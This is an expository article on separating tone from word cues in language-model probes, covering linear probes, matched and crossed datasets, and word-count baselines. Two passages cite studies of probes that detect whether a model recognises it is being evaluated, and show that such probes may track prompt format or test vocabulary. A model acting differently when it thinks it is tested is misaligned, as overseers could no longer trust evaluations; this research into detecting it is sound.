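# Separating Tone from Word Cues in Language-Model Probes: Minimal-Pair and Paraphrase-Controlled Dialogue Datasets

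## Tone, wording and what a probe can read

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether those numbers carry information about a property of the text. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. It may also be tone, which is the attitude or emotion an utterance conveys towards the listener or the topic, as distinct from what it asserts or requests. Tone is hard to probe for because writers convey it mostly through word choice, so a probe that separates angry messages from calm ones may depend on the words alone.

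A customer writes to a shop, "My order arrived broken. Please send a replacement by Friday." An angrier customer writes, "My order arrived broken AGAIN. Send a replacement by Friday or I'm done with you people." A classifier that tells thousands of such messages apart may have detected anger. But the second message is also longer (sixteen words against ten), has a word in capitals, lacks "please", contains a threat, and reports that this has happened before. Any of these differences could separate the messages if it were common enough in the angry ones and rare in the calm ones.

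### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each for every question, all from the last token of the prompt. The last token is a common choice because these models process text from left to right, so its hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt.

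Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying individual layers. Such a probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models:

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}h_{\ell} + b_{\text{probe}})$$

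Here $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ are the weights and the constant, and $g$ turns the sum into a label or a probability. With two labels, angry and calm, the weights define a single direction in the space of hidden states. The further a message's hidden state lies along that direction, the higher the probe's score for anger.

Training means choosing the weights that give the smallest error on labelled examples, while the language model itself stays unchanged. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, who probed for the kind of outside help a user's query calls for, minimised this quantity:

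$$\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i(w^{\top}x_i + b)\right)\right) + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The label $y_i$ is either 1 or −1, and $x_i$ is the hidden state. The first term grows when the weighted sum has the wrong sign for the label. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. For the same reason, researchers test a probe on held-out examples, which it was not trained on. Choo and colleagues trained on 1,600 queries, used 160 others to pick the best layer, and reported accuracy on a further 920. They wrote many of the queries in families of eight that shared a scenario, and kept each family within one set so that the probe could not benefit at test time from having seen a scenario in training.

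If a tone probe scores 95% on held-out messages, a linear rule can predict the label from the hidden states, but the score doesn't show which feature of the messages the rule depends on. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the probe, the model and the dataset together. Nothing in the formula above refers to anger, and training favours any weighting that lowers the error. If the angry messages in a collection tend to be long or to mention refunds, a direction for length or for refunds will lower it. Held-out examples don't reveal this problem, because they usually come from the same collection and have the same regularities.

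A probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this with control tasks. They give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity, so a probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the random one would have a selectivity of only five points. The method suits properties of single words, but tone is usually a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply the method to those.

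Probing a deeper layer also doesn't reliably remove word cues. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to recover each input token from its own hidden state. Recovery gets worse in the middle layers, but the models may still be sensitive to surface wording there. The pattern across depth is too irregular to support a simple division between early layers that encode words and later layers that encode meaning.

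A successful probe can depend on quite mundane features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced probe scores in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, back to simpler features computed earlier in the network. For a toxicity probe, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal: one responds to derogatory language about people's mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs. The probe relied on these features even though the toxicity data came in paired contexts meant to prevent keywords alone from determining the label. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it seems to mark the kind of text rather than its sentiment. The tracing uses an approximate substitute for part of the model and cannot detect features that the substitute misses.

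A probe does not show whether the model uses the information it finds, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of the method. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that fed only the toxicity probe, the probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next token did not change on any prompt. When they removed the features that fed only the next token, the token changed on every prompt and the probe's score hardly moved. One predicted token is a narrow test of use, but a high probe score does not guarantee that the features behind it affect even that token.

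### What travels with tone

Several other properties of a text tend to vary with its tone, and people conflate them in everyday speech. The examples below are invented and set in the scenario of the customer with the broken order.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The attitude an utterance conveys towards the listener or the matter | "I have told you this three times already." |
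| Emotion felt by the speaker | The state of the person, which the text may hide | A furious customer writes: "Kindly confirm receipt." |
| Emotion of a described situation | What people would usually feel in the events described | "The driver lost his home in the fire," in an insurer's log |
| Sentiment | A positive or negative evaluation | "The zip is badly made." |
| Politeness | The care a speaker takes to respect the listener and not impose | "Would you mind checking the address?" |
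| Topic | What the text is about | "Refunds take five working days." |

The hardest distinction to draw is between what a speaker feels and the emotion associated with the event they describe. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader, and the sentence doesn't show what they feel. Mohammad argues that developers must decide beforehand whether to label such sentences negative or neutral for the speaker. A probe trained on a dataset that mixes the two policies would learn a mixture of them.

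A probe's target also depends on who supplies the labels. Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, describes an experiment in which people wrote about an event that had caused them a particular emotion, and readers tried to infer the emotion from the text. One participant wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers took this as sad, but the writer had felt proud. A probe trained on the readers' labels would therefore have a different target for this sentence than one trained on the writers' labels.

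Sentiment is coarser than emotion. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) defines sentiment, in the narrower of two senses, as the positive, neutral or negative orientation of an opinion. Anger and grief are both negative, so a sentiment probe doesn't have to distinguish them. Klinger adds that anger and sadness differ in structure, since one can be angry *at* a friend but hardly sad *at* one. Anger has a target, and when the target is the listener, the anger is part of the speaker's tone.

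Politeness can vary independently of sentiment. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) give the example of someone who thinks a friend's poem was bad but says it "wasn't terrible", which softens the manner while the opinion stays unfavourable. They also distinguish "positive" politeness, which affirms the listener through compliments and interest, from "negative" politeness, which reduces the imposition through hedges and indirect questions; both work through word choice.

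### The case of "please"

Suppose a researcher collects 100 polite and 100 rude requests, and "please" occurs in 80 of the polite ones and 10 of the rude ones. A rule that labels a request polite if it contains "please", and rude otherwise, gets 80 polite and 90 rude requests right, which is 85% of the 200. A probe that also scores 85% on this collection does no better than this one-word rule.

The 30 requests on which the rule fails, 20 polite ones without "please" and 10 rude ones with it, are far more informative. A probe that depends on "please" alone gets all 30 wrong, while one that draws on more than that word should get many of them right. This difference is hard to see in the overall score because the 30 requests make up only 15% of the collection. The researcher could also balance the word so that it occurs in 45 polite and 45 rude requests. The rule would then get 45 polite and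 55 rude requests right, or 50%, the same as guessing. Other word cues, such as "thanks" and "would you mind", would remain.

Real requests containing "please" can differ in politeness depending on where the word appears. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), five people rated each of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question site Stack Exchange. On a scale where the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7, Wikipedia requests with "please" in mid-sentence ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49, while those that began with it ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30. A classifier that only counts single words cannot tell these two uses apart.

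Even so, word counts alone predicted politeness fairly well. The same researchers trained a word-count classifier to separate the most polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter, and it reached 79.84% accuracy, compared with 86.72% for human raters. On Stack Exchange requests, its accuracy fell to 64.23%, while human raters reached 80.89%. Much of what the classifier had learned was evidently specific to Wikipedia. These figures exclude the middle half of the requests, where the raters agreed much less.

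The link is even weaker in speech. In *The Magic Word?*, Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2025) examined about 17 hours of video of everyday English conversation, mostly among friends and family, and found "please" in 69 of 1,060 request attempts, or 7%. People typically used it when the other person had already shown reluctance or was busy with something else. A missing "please" is therefore weak evidence that a request is rude, and its presence may be a sign of friction.

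### Why tone is harder to isolate than grammar

The simplest safeguard against such shortcuts is a word-only baseline, a classifier whose only input is which words occur and how often. A bag-of-words classifier uses the plain counts, while TF-IDF gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. The researcher trains the baseline and the probe on the same examples and compares them on the same test set. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets than a probe trained on a model's hidden states.

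Choo and colleagues made the comparison stricter with 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the query already contains the number needed. Their probes beat the strongest baseline on this set by about 20 to 24 percentage points. A gap of that size is good evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond surface vocabulary. It does not show what that information is, and for a tone probe it might be, for example, the topic or plot of the conversation.

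A stricter approach is to control the texts themselves by using minimal pairs, which are two texts or recordings that differ in one specified respect and are otherwise identical. Grammar suits this approach because changing one letter can make a sentence ungrammatical. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, used a benchmark with 67 tasks of 1,000 sentence pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Grammar is probed in much the same way as any other property. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, fits a logistic classifier to the hidden state of a sentence's last token, generally a punctuation mark.

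Yet even here, minimal pairs did not remove word cues from every task. He and colleagues also tried a crude baseline that gives each word the same vector in every context and averages the vectors over the sentence. It scored above 0.9 out of 1 on 26 of the 67 tasks, and they excluded those tasks from the rest of their analysis. If the same few words mark the ungrammatical sentence in pair after pair, a classifier can identify it from those words alone.

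Tone is harder to isolate, because English has no word ending that makes a sentence angry. The writer has to change the words, which usually changes the content too. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) contains 600 pairs matched in sentence frame and token length, one of which contrasts "you blamed me" with "you praised me". But blame and praise are different events, and each verb is a lexical cue, meaning a word whose presence alone predicts the label. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) compares seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, by adding text such as "Your wisdom and logic are beyond question." The underlying question can stay the same, but the sycophantic version now contains a compliment.

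A sentence can convey feeling without obvious emotion words. Mohammad's example, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", conveys frustration without one overtly negative word. He also notes that writing lacks the stress and intonation of speech. In speech, a talker can say the same sentence in a different tone of voice, and *Your Tone Says It All* (Roche, Peters and Dale, 2014) had four talkers do this.

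Most researchers studying written tone therefore settle for matched pairs, two texts that share listed features such as content, length and characters but differ in wording. For example, "My order arrived broken. Please send a replacement by Friday" could be paired with "My order arrived broken. Have a replacement here by Friday." Both have ten words and make the same complaint with the same deadline, but the second is curt. Because the wording still differs, a careful study also includes a paraphrase control, which changes the wording but not the tone, such as "My order came damaged. Please send a new one by Friday." If this paraphrase changes a probe's score about as much as the curt version does, rewording alone could explain the whole effect.

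Researchers have studied in theory what pairing can remove and have compared probes with word counts on ordinary labelled text. Some groups write scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, or change one number in a prompt and keep every word the same. Others rewrite the same request in different tones alongside neutral paraphrases, or train representations of writing style on texts from the same conversation so that topic is a weaker cue. Recordings allow the cleanest contrast because the same words can be spoken in different voices.

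## What a matched pair can and cannot prove

A matched pair keeps the content of a message the same while its tone changes. To see what this achieves, suppose that the hidden state of a message is a sum of four vectors:

$$h = c + \tau t + \omega w + \varepsilon$$

The vector $c$ represents the content, such as the broken order and the Friday deadline. The vector $t$ is the shift that an angry tone produces, and $\tau$ is 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one. The vector $w$ is the shift that harsh wording produces (insults, capitals, no "please"), and $\omega$ is 1 for harsh wording and 0 for courteous wording. The noise $\varepsilon$ is whatever is specific to the individual message.

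Tone and wording have separate terms because they don't always match. A furious customer may write politely, and someone thanking a friend for a birthday present may write "You idiot, you shouldn't have."

### What subtraction removes

Take an angry and a calm version of the same complaint and subtract one hidden state from the other. If the angry version has the harsh wording, the result is:

$$h_{\text{angry}} - h_{\text{calm}} = t + w + (\varepsilon_{\text{angry}} - \varepsilon_{\text{calm}})$$

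The great strength of pairing is that it removes the content without the researcher having to measure it or even know what it was. Averaging over many pairs then reduces the noise but not $w$, which is the same in every pair, so a thousand more pairs would only give a more precise estimate of $t + w$.

How much this matters depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose the tone effect $t$ has length 1, the wording effect $w$ has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The mean difference $t + w$ then has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean difference has a cosine of 1/3.16, or 0.32, with the tone direction and 3/3.16, or 0.95, with the wording direction, so a researcher who calls it the tone direction has mislabeled a direction that mostly reflects wording.

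Now let the wording agree with the tone in only a fraction $p$ of the pairs and be reversed in the rest, so that the angry version is courteous and the calm one harsh. The reversed pairs contribute $t - w$, and the average becomes:

$$\bar{d} = t + (2p - 1)\,w, \qquad \cos(\bar{d}, t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9(2p-1)^2}}$$

For each direction, the last column below shows the angry message's score minus the calm one's on a new reversed pair. A negative number means the calm message scores higher for anger.

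| Pairs in which wording agrees with tone | Wording effect left in the average | Cosine with tone | Score gap on a reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.32 | −8 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.55 | −3.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.86 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | +1 |

At 60% agreement, the direction looks close to tone but still puts the reversed pair in the wrong order. The order is right only when agreement falls below about 56%. It is also risky to let a coin toss decide which member of each pair gets the harsh wording, because a 55 to 45 split is quite ordinary in 100 pairs and leaves a wording effect of 0.3. Fixing the split at 50 to 50 is safer.

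These figures describe the mean difference. A trained probe can do better when some pairs are reversed, because its errors on those pairs push its weights towards tone. With 100% agreement there are no reversed pairs, so many directions fit the training data equally well, and the penalty on large weights favours one near $t + w$.

There is good evidence that sharing content across labels removes content cues. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell English Bible translations apart while varying how many passages the translations shared. With two translations and no shared passages, a classifier could learn which passages belonged to which translation. It scored 94.9% on a test set built the same way, but only 55.3%, close to chance, when both translations covered the same passages. Accuracy on this second test rose steadily with the overlap in training,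 from 65.4% at an overlap of 0.2 to 81.8% at 0.6 and 86.7% when all passages were shared. But sharing passages cancels only $c$, not $w$, because a classifier can still recognise a translation by its characteristic words.

The same gap can appear in carefully matched probe data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe meant to distinguish tests of the model from ordinary use, built from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task in two versions, one as ordinary use, such as a user's request for help, and the other with an explicit reference to a benchmark or test. The two versions match in style, length and topic, so the probe is unlikely to have picked up any of those. However, only the test version in each pair uses test-like wording, so the resulting direction could reflect either recognition of a test or the vocabulary of testing. More pairs of the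 same kind wouldn't show which.

### Crossing tone with wording

A crossed design is a dataset in which two factors appear in every combination. For tone and wording this means four versions of each message:

| | Harsh wording | Courteous wording |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | "A third broken lamp. Are you people idiots?" | "Kindly explain why a third lamp has arrived broken." |
| Calm | "Third broken lamp, you idiots! No rush, I'm still laughing." | "A third lamp has arrived broken. Could you please send another?" |

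Subtracting calm from angry within the harsh column gives $t$, since both messages have $\omega = 1$. The courteous column also gives $t$, as does the average of the two. Pairing alone can't isolate $t$, because tone and wording both change in a pair's only comparison. The four cells also allow a check on the additive model. If the angry-minus-calm difference differs between the columns, the effect of tone depends on the wording, and a single tone vector is too simple a description.

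Research on truth provides the best-studied example. Earlier studies had found that a classifier trained on the hidden states of true and false affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with an additive model of their own, which they fitted to hidden states by least squares:

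$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for topic $i$, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. A cue such as "Bhopal and India belong together" would behave like $t_P$, since it indicates that an affirmative statement is true and that a negated one is false.

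With only affirmative statements, $t_G$ and $t_P$ always occur together, as in the 100% row of the first table, and a classifier learns their sum. An equal mix of affirmative and negated statements corresponds to the 50% row. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes how to calculate both directions from a dataset with each fact in four forms. Adding the true-minus-false differences for affirmative and negated statements gives the general direction, and subtracting one from the other gives the direction tied to polarity.

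Bürger and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On affirmative and negated statements together, $t_G$ reached 0.98. On its own, $t_P$ scored near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, ranking the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. The two-direction model fits only part of what the hidden states contain. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance after the researchers removed topic averages and averaged over statements, but for only about 10% of the raw variance. Statements about cities also remained separable after the researchers removed both directions, so that topic contained other cues to truth.

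The layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-bound direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 scored near-perfectly on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. A tone probe could likewise follow wording at one layer and tone at another. The model may matter as well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

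Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared a confounded training set with a crossed one, again for probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while users write freely. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as free-form test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled as tests.

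| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free-form | User requests, free-form | User requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The confounded probe followed the format in all four columns, but it would have looked almost perfect if tested only on the first and third. The second row is slightly less impressive than it looks because the crossed probe trained on examples from all four cells, while the confounded probe trained on only two. The crossed probe could also have learned to recognise ShareGPT, since all the user requests came from that collection and none of the tests did. Crossing doesn't rule this out because it controls only for the factor that the researcher crosses.

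*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) checks for this problem by training the same kind of probe to predict which dataset a text came from. If that probe does about as well as the one trained on the intended label, the results don't show whether the original probe detects the label or the dataset. For tone, the equivalent check would be to train a probe to predict who wrote each message or which model generated it.

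A full set of four cells is not always possible, but adding one missing kind of example can help. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* separates whether a model answers a question correctly from whether the question is about events before its training data ended. These labels are nearly identical in a dataset of easy old questions and unanswerable new ones. The paper therefore adds obscure old questions that the model gets wrong and tests the correctness probe on old questions only. The equivalent for tone would be to add angry messages in courteous language and test the probe only on courteously worded messages.

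### Editing a text until its label flips

Text classification researchers encountered the limits of pairing before most of this work on probes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) started from the fact that a classifier of film reviews learns to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, though neither word expresses an opinion. They sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews, half positive and half negative, and paid crowd workers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected the results over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision per review. Data of this kind became known as counterfactually augmented data.

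They then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested each classifier on both kinds of review. The table shows accuracy for a TF-IDF word-only baseline and for BERT, a language model they trained further on the task.

| Training reviews | Word-only, original | Word-only, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
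| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, both kinds | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

A word-only classifier trained on the originals performed at chance on the revisions. Training on twice as many original reviews hardly helped, as the last row shows. Training on both members of each pair did help, because a worker who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one left the word "horror" in place, so it occurred equally often under both labels. This corresponds to the content term cancelling in the additive model.

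In the same table, the word-only classifier reached 87.3% on the revised reviews, so the combined data could still be classified largely by which words occur. The workers' most frequent changes included removing "great" and "good" and adding "bad". Such pairs are fine for a sentiment classifier, since those words do express the opinion, but they are weak evidence that a probe detects more than words. The editing also left traces that let BERT distinguish original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy.

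In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) argue that pairs can also cancel useful cues. Their main example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a sentence saying that two children are eating a pizza, an editor makes "The two children are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. If every editor changes the verb, numbers are the same in both members of every pair, and a classifier learns to ignore them just as it learns to ignore "horror".

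They make this precise with a linear model. Each example has genuine features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which only accompany it. If the edits change all the genuine features, training on the pairs removes all reliance on the spurious ones. If the edits change only some of the genuine features, training treats the unchanged ones as spurious too. Under their assumptions, with the total signal in the genuine features scaled to 1, training on incomplete edits gives a larger error than training without edits whenever the edited features carry less than about 0.77 of the squared signal.

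Their experiments partly support this. They sorted human edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 examples plus 700 edited versions of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. But it scored 67.8% on word replacements and 55.0% on negation edits, where the ordinary model scored 75.2% and 69.3%. Training on phrase replacements, however, beat training on ordinary examples for both insertions and word replacements, probably because replacing whole phrases covers many kinds of change. With the total held at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset.

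The edits also made "not" an even better shortcut for predicting contradiction, because editors often created contradictions by adding a negation. On a test where negation words are misleading, the model trained on edited pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for the one trained on ordinary examples.

A set of tone pairs can fail in two opposite ways. If the same insults mark every angry version, the difference between the paired versions includes those insults as well as the tone. The difference also leaves out sarcasm and icy formality if every writer uses only insults to show anger. Adding more similar pairs fixes neither problem.

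One response is to allow bigger changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite review sentences towards the opposite sentiment while keeping words for the main concepts, such as "film" or "source material". Adding these rewrites to film-review training data raised a classifier's accuracy on Amazon product reviews to about 92%, compared with 90% and 91% for two automatic methods that made minimal edits. Human minimal edits also reached 92%. Rewrites with no constraint on the content did worse, so some similarity to the original was useful. But when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about half of the more closely matched rewrites had changed the sentiment. Loose rewrites may be good for training a classifier, but a pair cannot show what a probe has learned if its label may be wrong.

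### Can tone be separated from wording?

All of this arithmetic assumes that tone has its own vector, which some would dispute. A reader of a written message has only the words and marks on the page. A language model computes the same hidden states for identical messages in identical contexts, so no probe can tell them apart. Written tone must therefore consist of choices of wording, either in the message or around it. On this view, removing every word that predicts anger removes part of the anger, so a lower probe score afterwards doesn't show that the probe was wrong.

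Some definitions of style support this. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, treats vocabulary as the foundation of style and a persuasive or critical tone as a higher level of it. In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) tried to change the sentiment of texts while preserving their content, and found that gains on one goal came at the expense of others. They concluded that style could not be usefully separated from content within those systems. This is weaker evidence about tone, because the systems had no parallel texts to learn from and a change of sentiment is arguably a change of content. Kaushik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they deleted the edited passages, which contained the opinion-bearing words, from the training reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 49.2%, so it had learned nothing useful from the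 remaining text.

The opposing view is that a tone is what different wordings have in common. "Are you people idiots?" and "Kindly explain why a third lamp has arrived broken" share almost no vocabulary, but a person recognises anger in both. A direction that responds to only one of them would represent insults or stiff formality rather than anger. Research on rewriting texts in a new style makes a related assumption, which Troiano et al. state as "content can be styled in a controlled manner". *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) acknowledges that style and content are hard to separate clearly, and addresses this with parallel paraphrases, which state the same thing in two styles. Both works separate style from content but treat wording as part of style, so separating tone from wording requires a further step.

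Individual words alone do not determine tone. One worker in the film-review study kept the favourable words in "deep and realistic view" but turned the praise into mockery by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and adding "who are they kidding?". This is compatible with the first view if tone depends on the whole arrangement of words and not on a list of them. It remains in dispute whether the many arrangements that express one tone also share a direction in a model's hidden states. Researchers can test this by training a probe on one way of expressing anger, such as insults and capitals, and testing it on messages with other wording.

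| New messages | If tone consists in particular word choices | If the model represents tone across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Close synonyms of the old cues | The score stays high | The score stays high |
| Anger expressed through cold formality | The score falls as shared cues disappear, and a probe trained on these messages finds a different direction | The score stays high, and a probe trained on these messages finds a similar direction |
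| Affectionate messages full of insults | The insults pull the score towards anger | The score stays low |

Synonyms are therefore a weak test, though they are the easiest new wording to produce. Interpreting the other two rows requires ratings from human readers. If readers no longer find the reworded messages angry, the probe's score should fall on either view. If readers still find them angry but the probe's score falls, the probe has learned only some of the ways people express anger. Someone who thinks tone consists in word choice can accept that result and train on a wider range of wordings, but someone who expects a general representation would have to conclude that this probe hasn't found one.

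## Probes trained on labelled text, compared with counting words

To train most emotion probes, researchers collect texts that each have one emotion label, compute the hidden states and train a classifier to predict the label from them. Because the texts are neither matched in pairs nor part of a crossed design, their vocabulary, length, topic and origin can all vary with the emotion.

### Training on labelled utterances

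Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on about 400,000 short English texts. They sampled 300,000 Reddit comments and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, label each as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Because so many comments were neutral, they had Qwen rewrite some of the neutral ones to express an assigned emotion, and write about 60,000 new posts in the style of examples it had already labelled. Qwen then labelled the new texts.

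Each probe is a small two-layer network that takes the hidden state of the last token and predicts one of the seven labels, so it can also use patterns that a linear probe would miss. On a balanced test set, where guessing would score 14.3%, the probe on the final layer of Qwen3-8B reached 80.6%. Asking that model to name the emotion gave 78.7%. The difference was much larger for Qwen3-0.6B, with 71.7% for the probe and 51.0% for the direct question. The table shows how accuracy changed with depth in two other models.

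| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Final layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The first row doesn't show whether words alone carry information about emotion. The probe uses only the last token's vector, which before the first layer depends only on that token. In a chat format, the last token is typically the same marker after every message, so the probe receives the same input whatever the message says.

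Zhang and Zhong report no word-only baseline, and a probe could predict their labels from features other than emotion. Text length varies by label, with a median of 12 words for surprise and 27 for sadness. The language model wrote or rewrote 77% of the fear texts but at most 18% of the neutral ones, so a probe could also use the model's style to help predict the label. The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them, not people. For example, the paper prints a message labelled as sadness that reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

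Zhang and Zhong also trained a probe to recover the user's emotion from the model's hidden states as it writes its reply. The signal lasted for hundreds of tokens, longest for anger and fear. They suggest this is because the assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone when a user is upset. Topic could also explain much of the result, since a reply to someone who is afraid of an operation will keep mentioning the operation. The experiment has no control that separates tone from topic.

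In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) started with a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten in several emotions. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each text and extracted the main directions in which these averages vary. They then trained linear probes on hidden states projected onto those directions and tested them on eight human-written datasets, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Mean accuracy across five models ranged from 39% to 47%. This is above chance, though there is no single chance level because the datasets use different sets of emotions.

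They argue that surface features can't explain the common structure they found, because the datasets vary greatly in sentence length, word length and range of vocabulary, yet their emotions still line up with the synthetic ones. For contrast, they used GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, which fitted the emotion directions very badly. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, its distances were stretched by an average factor of 29, compared with about 0.8 to 1.0 for the emotion datasets.

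This is fairly good evidence against sentence length and similar features, but weak evidence against word cues. Tweets and headlines differ in length, but "scared" can accompany fear in both. Transfer between languages doesn't exclude word cues either, because a multilingual model may compute similar vectors for "scared" and its translations. Maths problems lack both emotion and emotion words, so they should fit badly under either explanation.

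The same concern applies to their analysis of single neurons. For each text, they recorded the highest value that a neuron reached on any token and measured how well that value separated one emotion from the others. In Llama 3.1-8B, an average of 75% of neurons per layer had an AUROC above 0.9. Because the method uses the highest value in the text, a neuron that responds to one conspicuous word can exceed that threshold.

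### Hidden states against TF-IDF

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, compared probes and word counts on the same texts. They used EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 crowdsourced conversations, each about a situation linked to a particular emotion. For each of ten emotions, they took 400 short situation descriptions and averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over each description. They trained on 3,200 of the descriptions, chose the best layer by cross-validation on those, and tested once on the other 800.

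| Classifier | Accuracy over ten emotions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on word vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Layer-11 probe that uses few dimensions | 60.9% |
| Layer-11 probe that uses all dimensions | 63.6% |

The third row covers the same depth at which Zhang and Zhong's probe was at chance. Accuracy is much higher here because this probe uses the average over all the tokens, so it has information from every word. The probe at layer 11 beat TF-IDF by nine percentage points, or about 72 of the 800 descriptions, but word counts alone gave most of its improvement over guessing.

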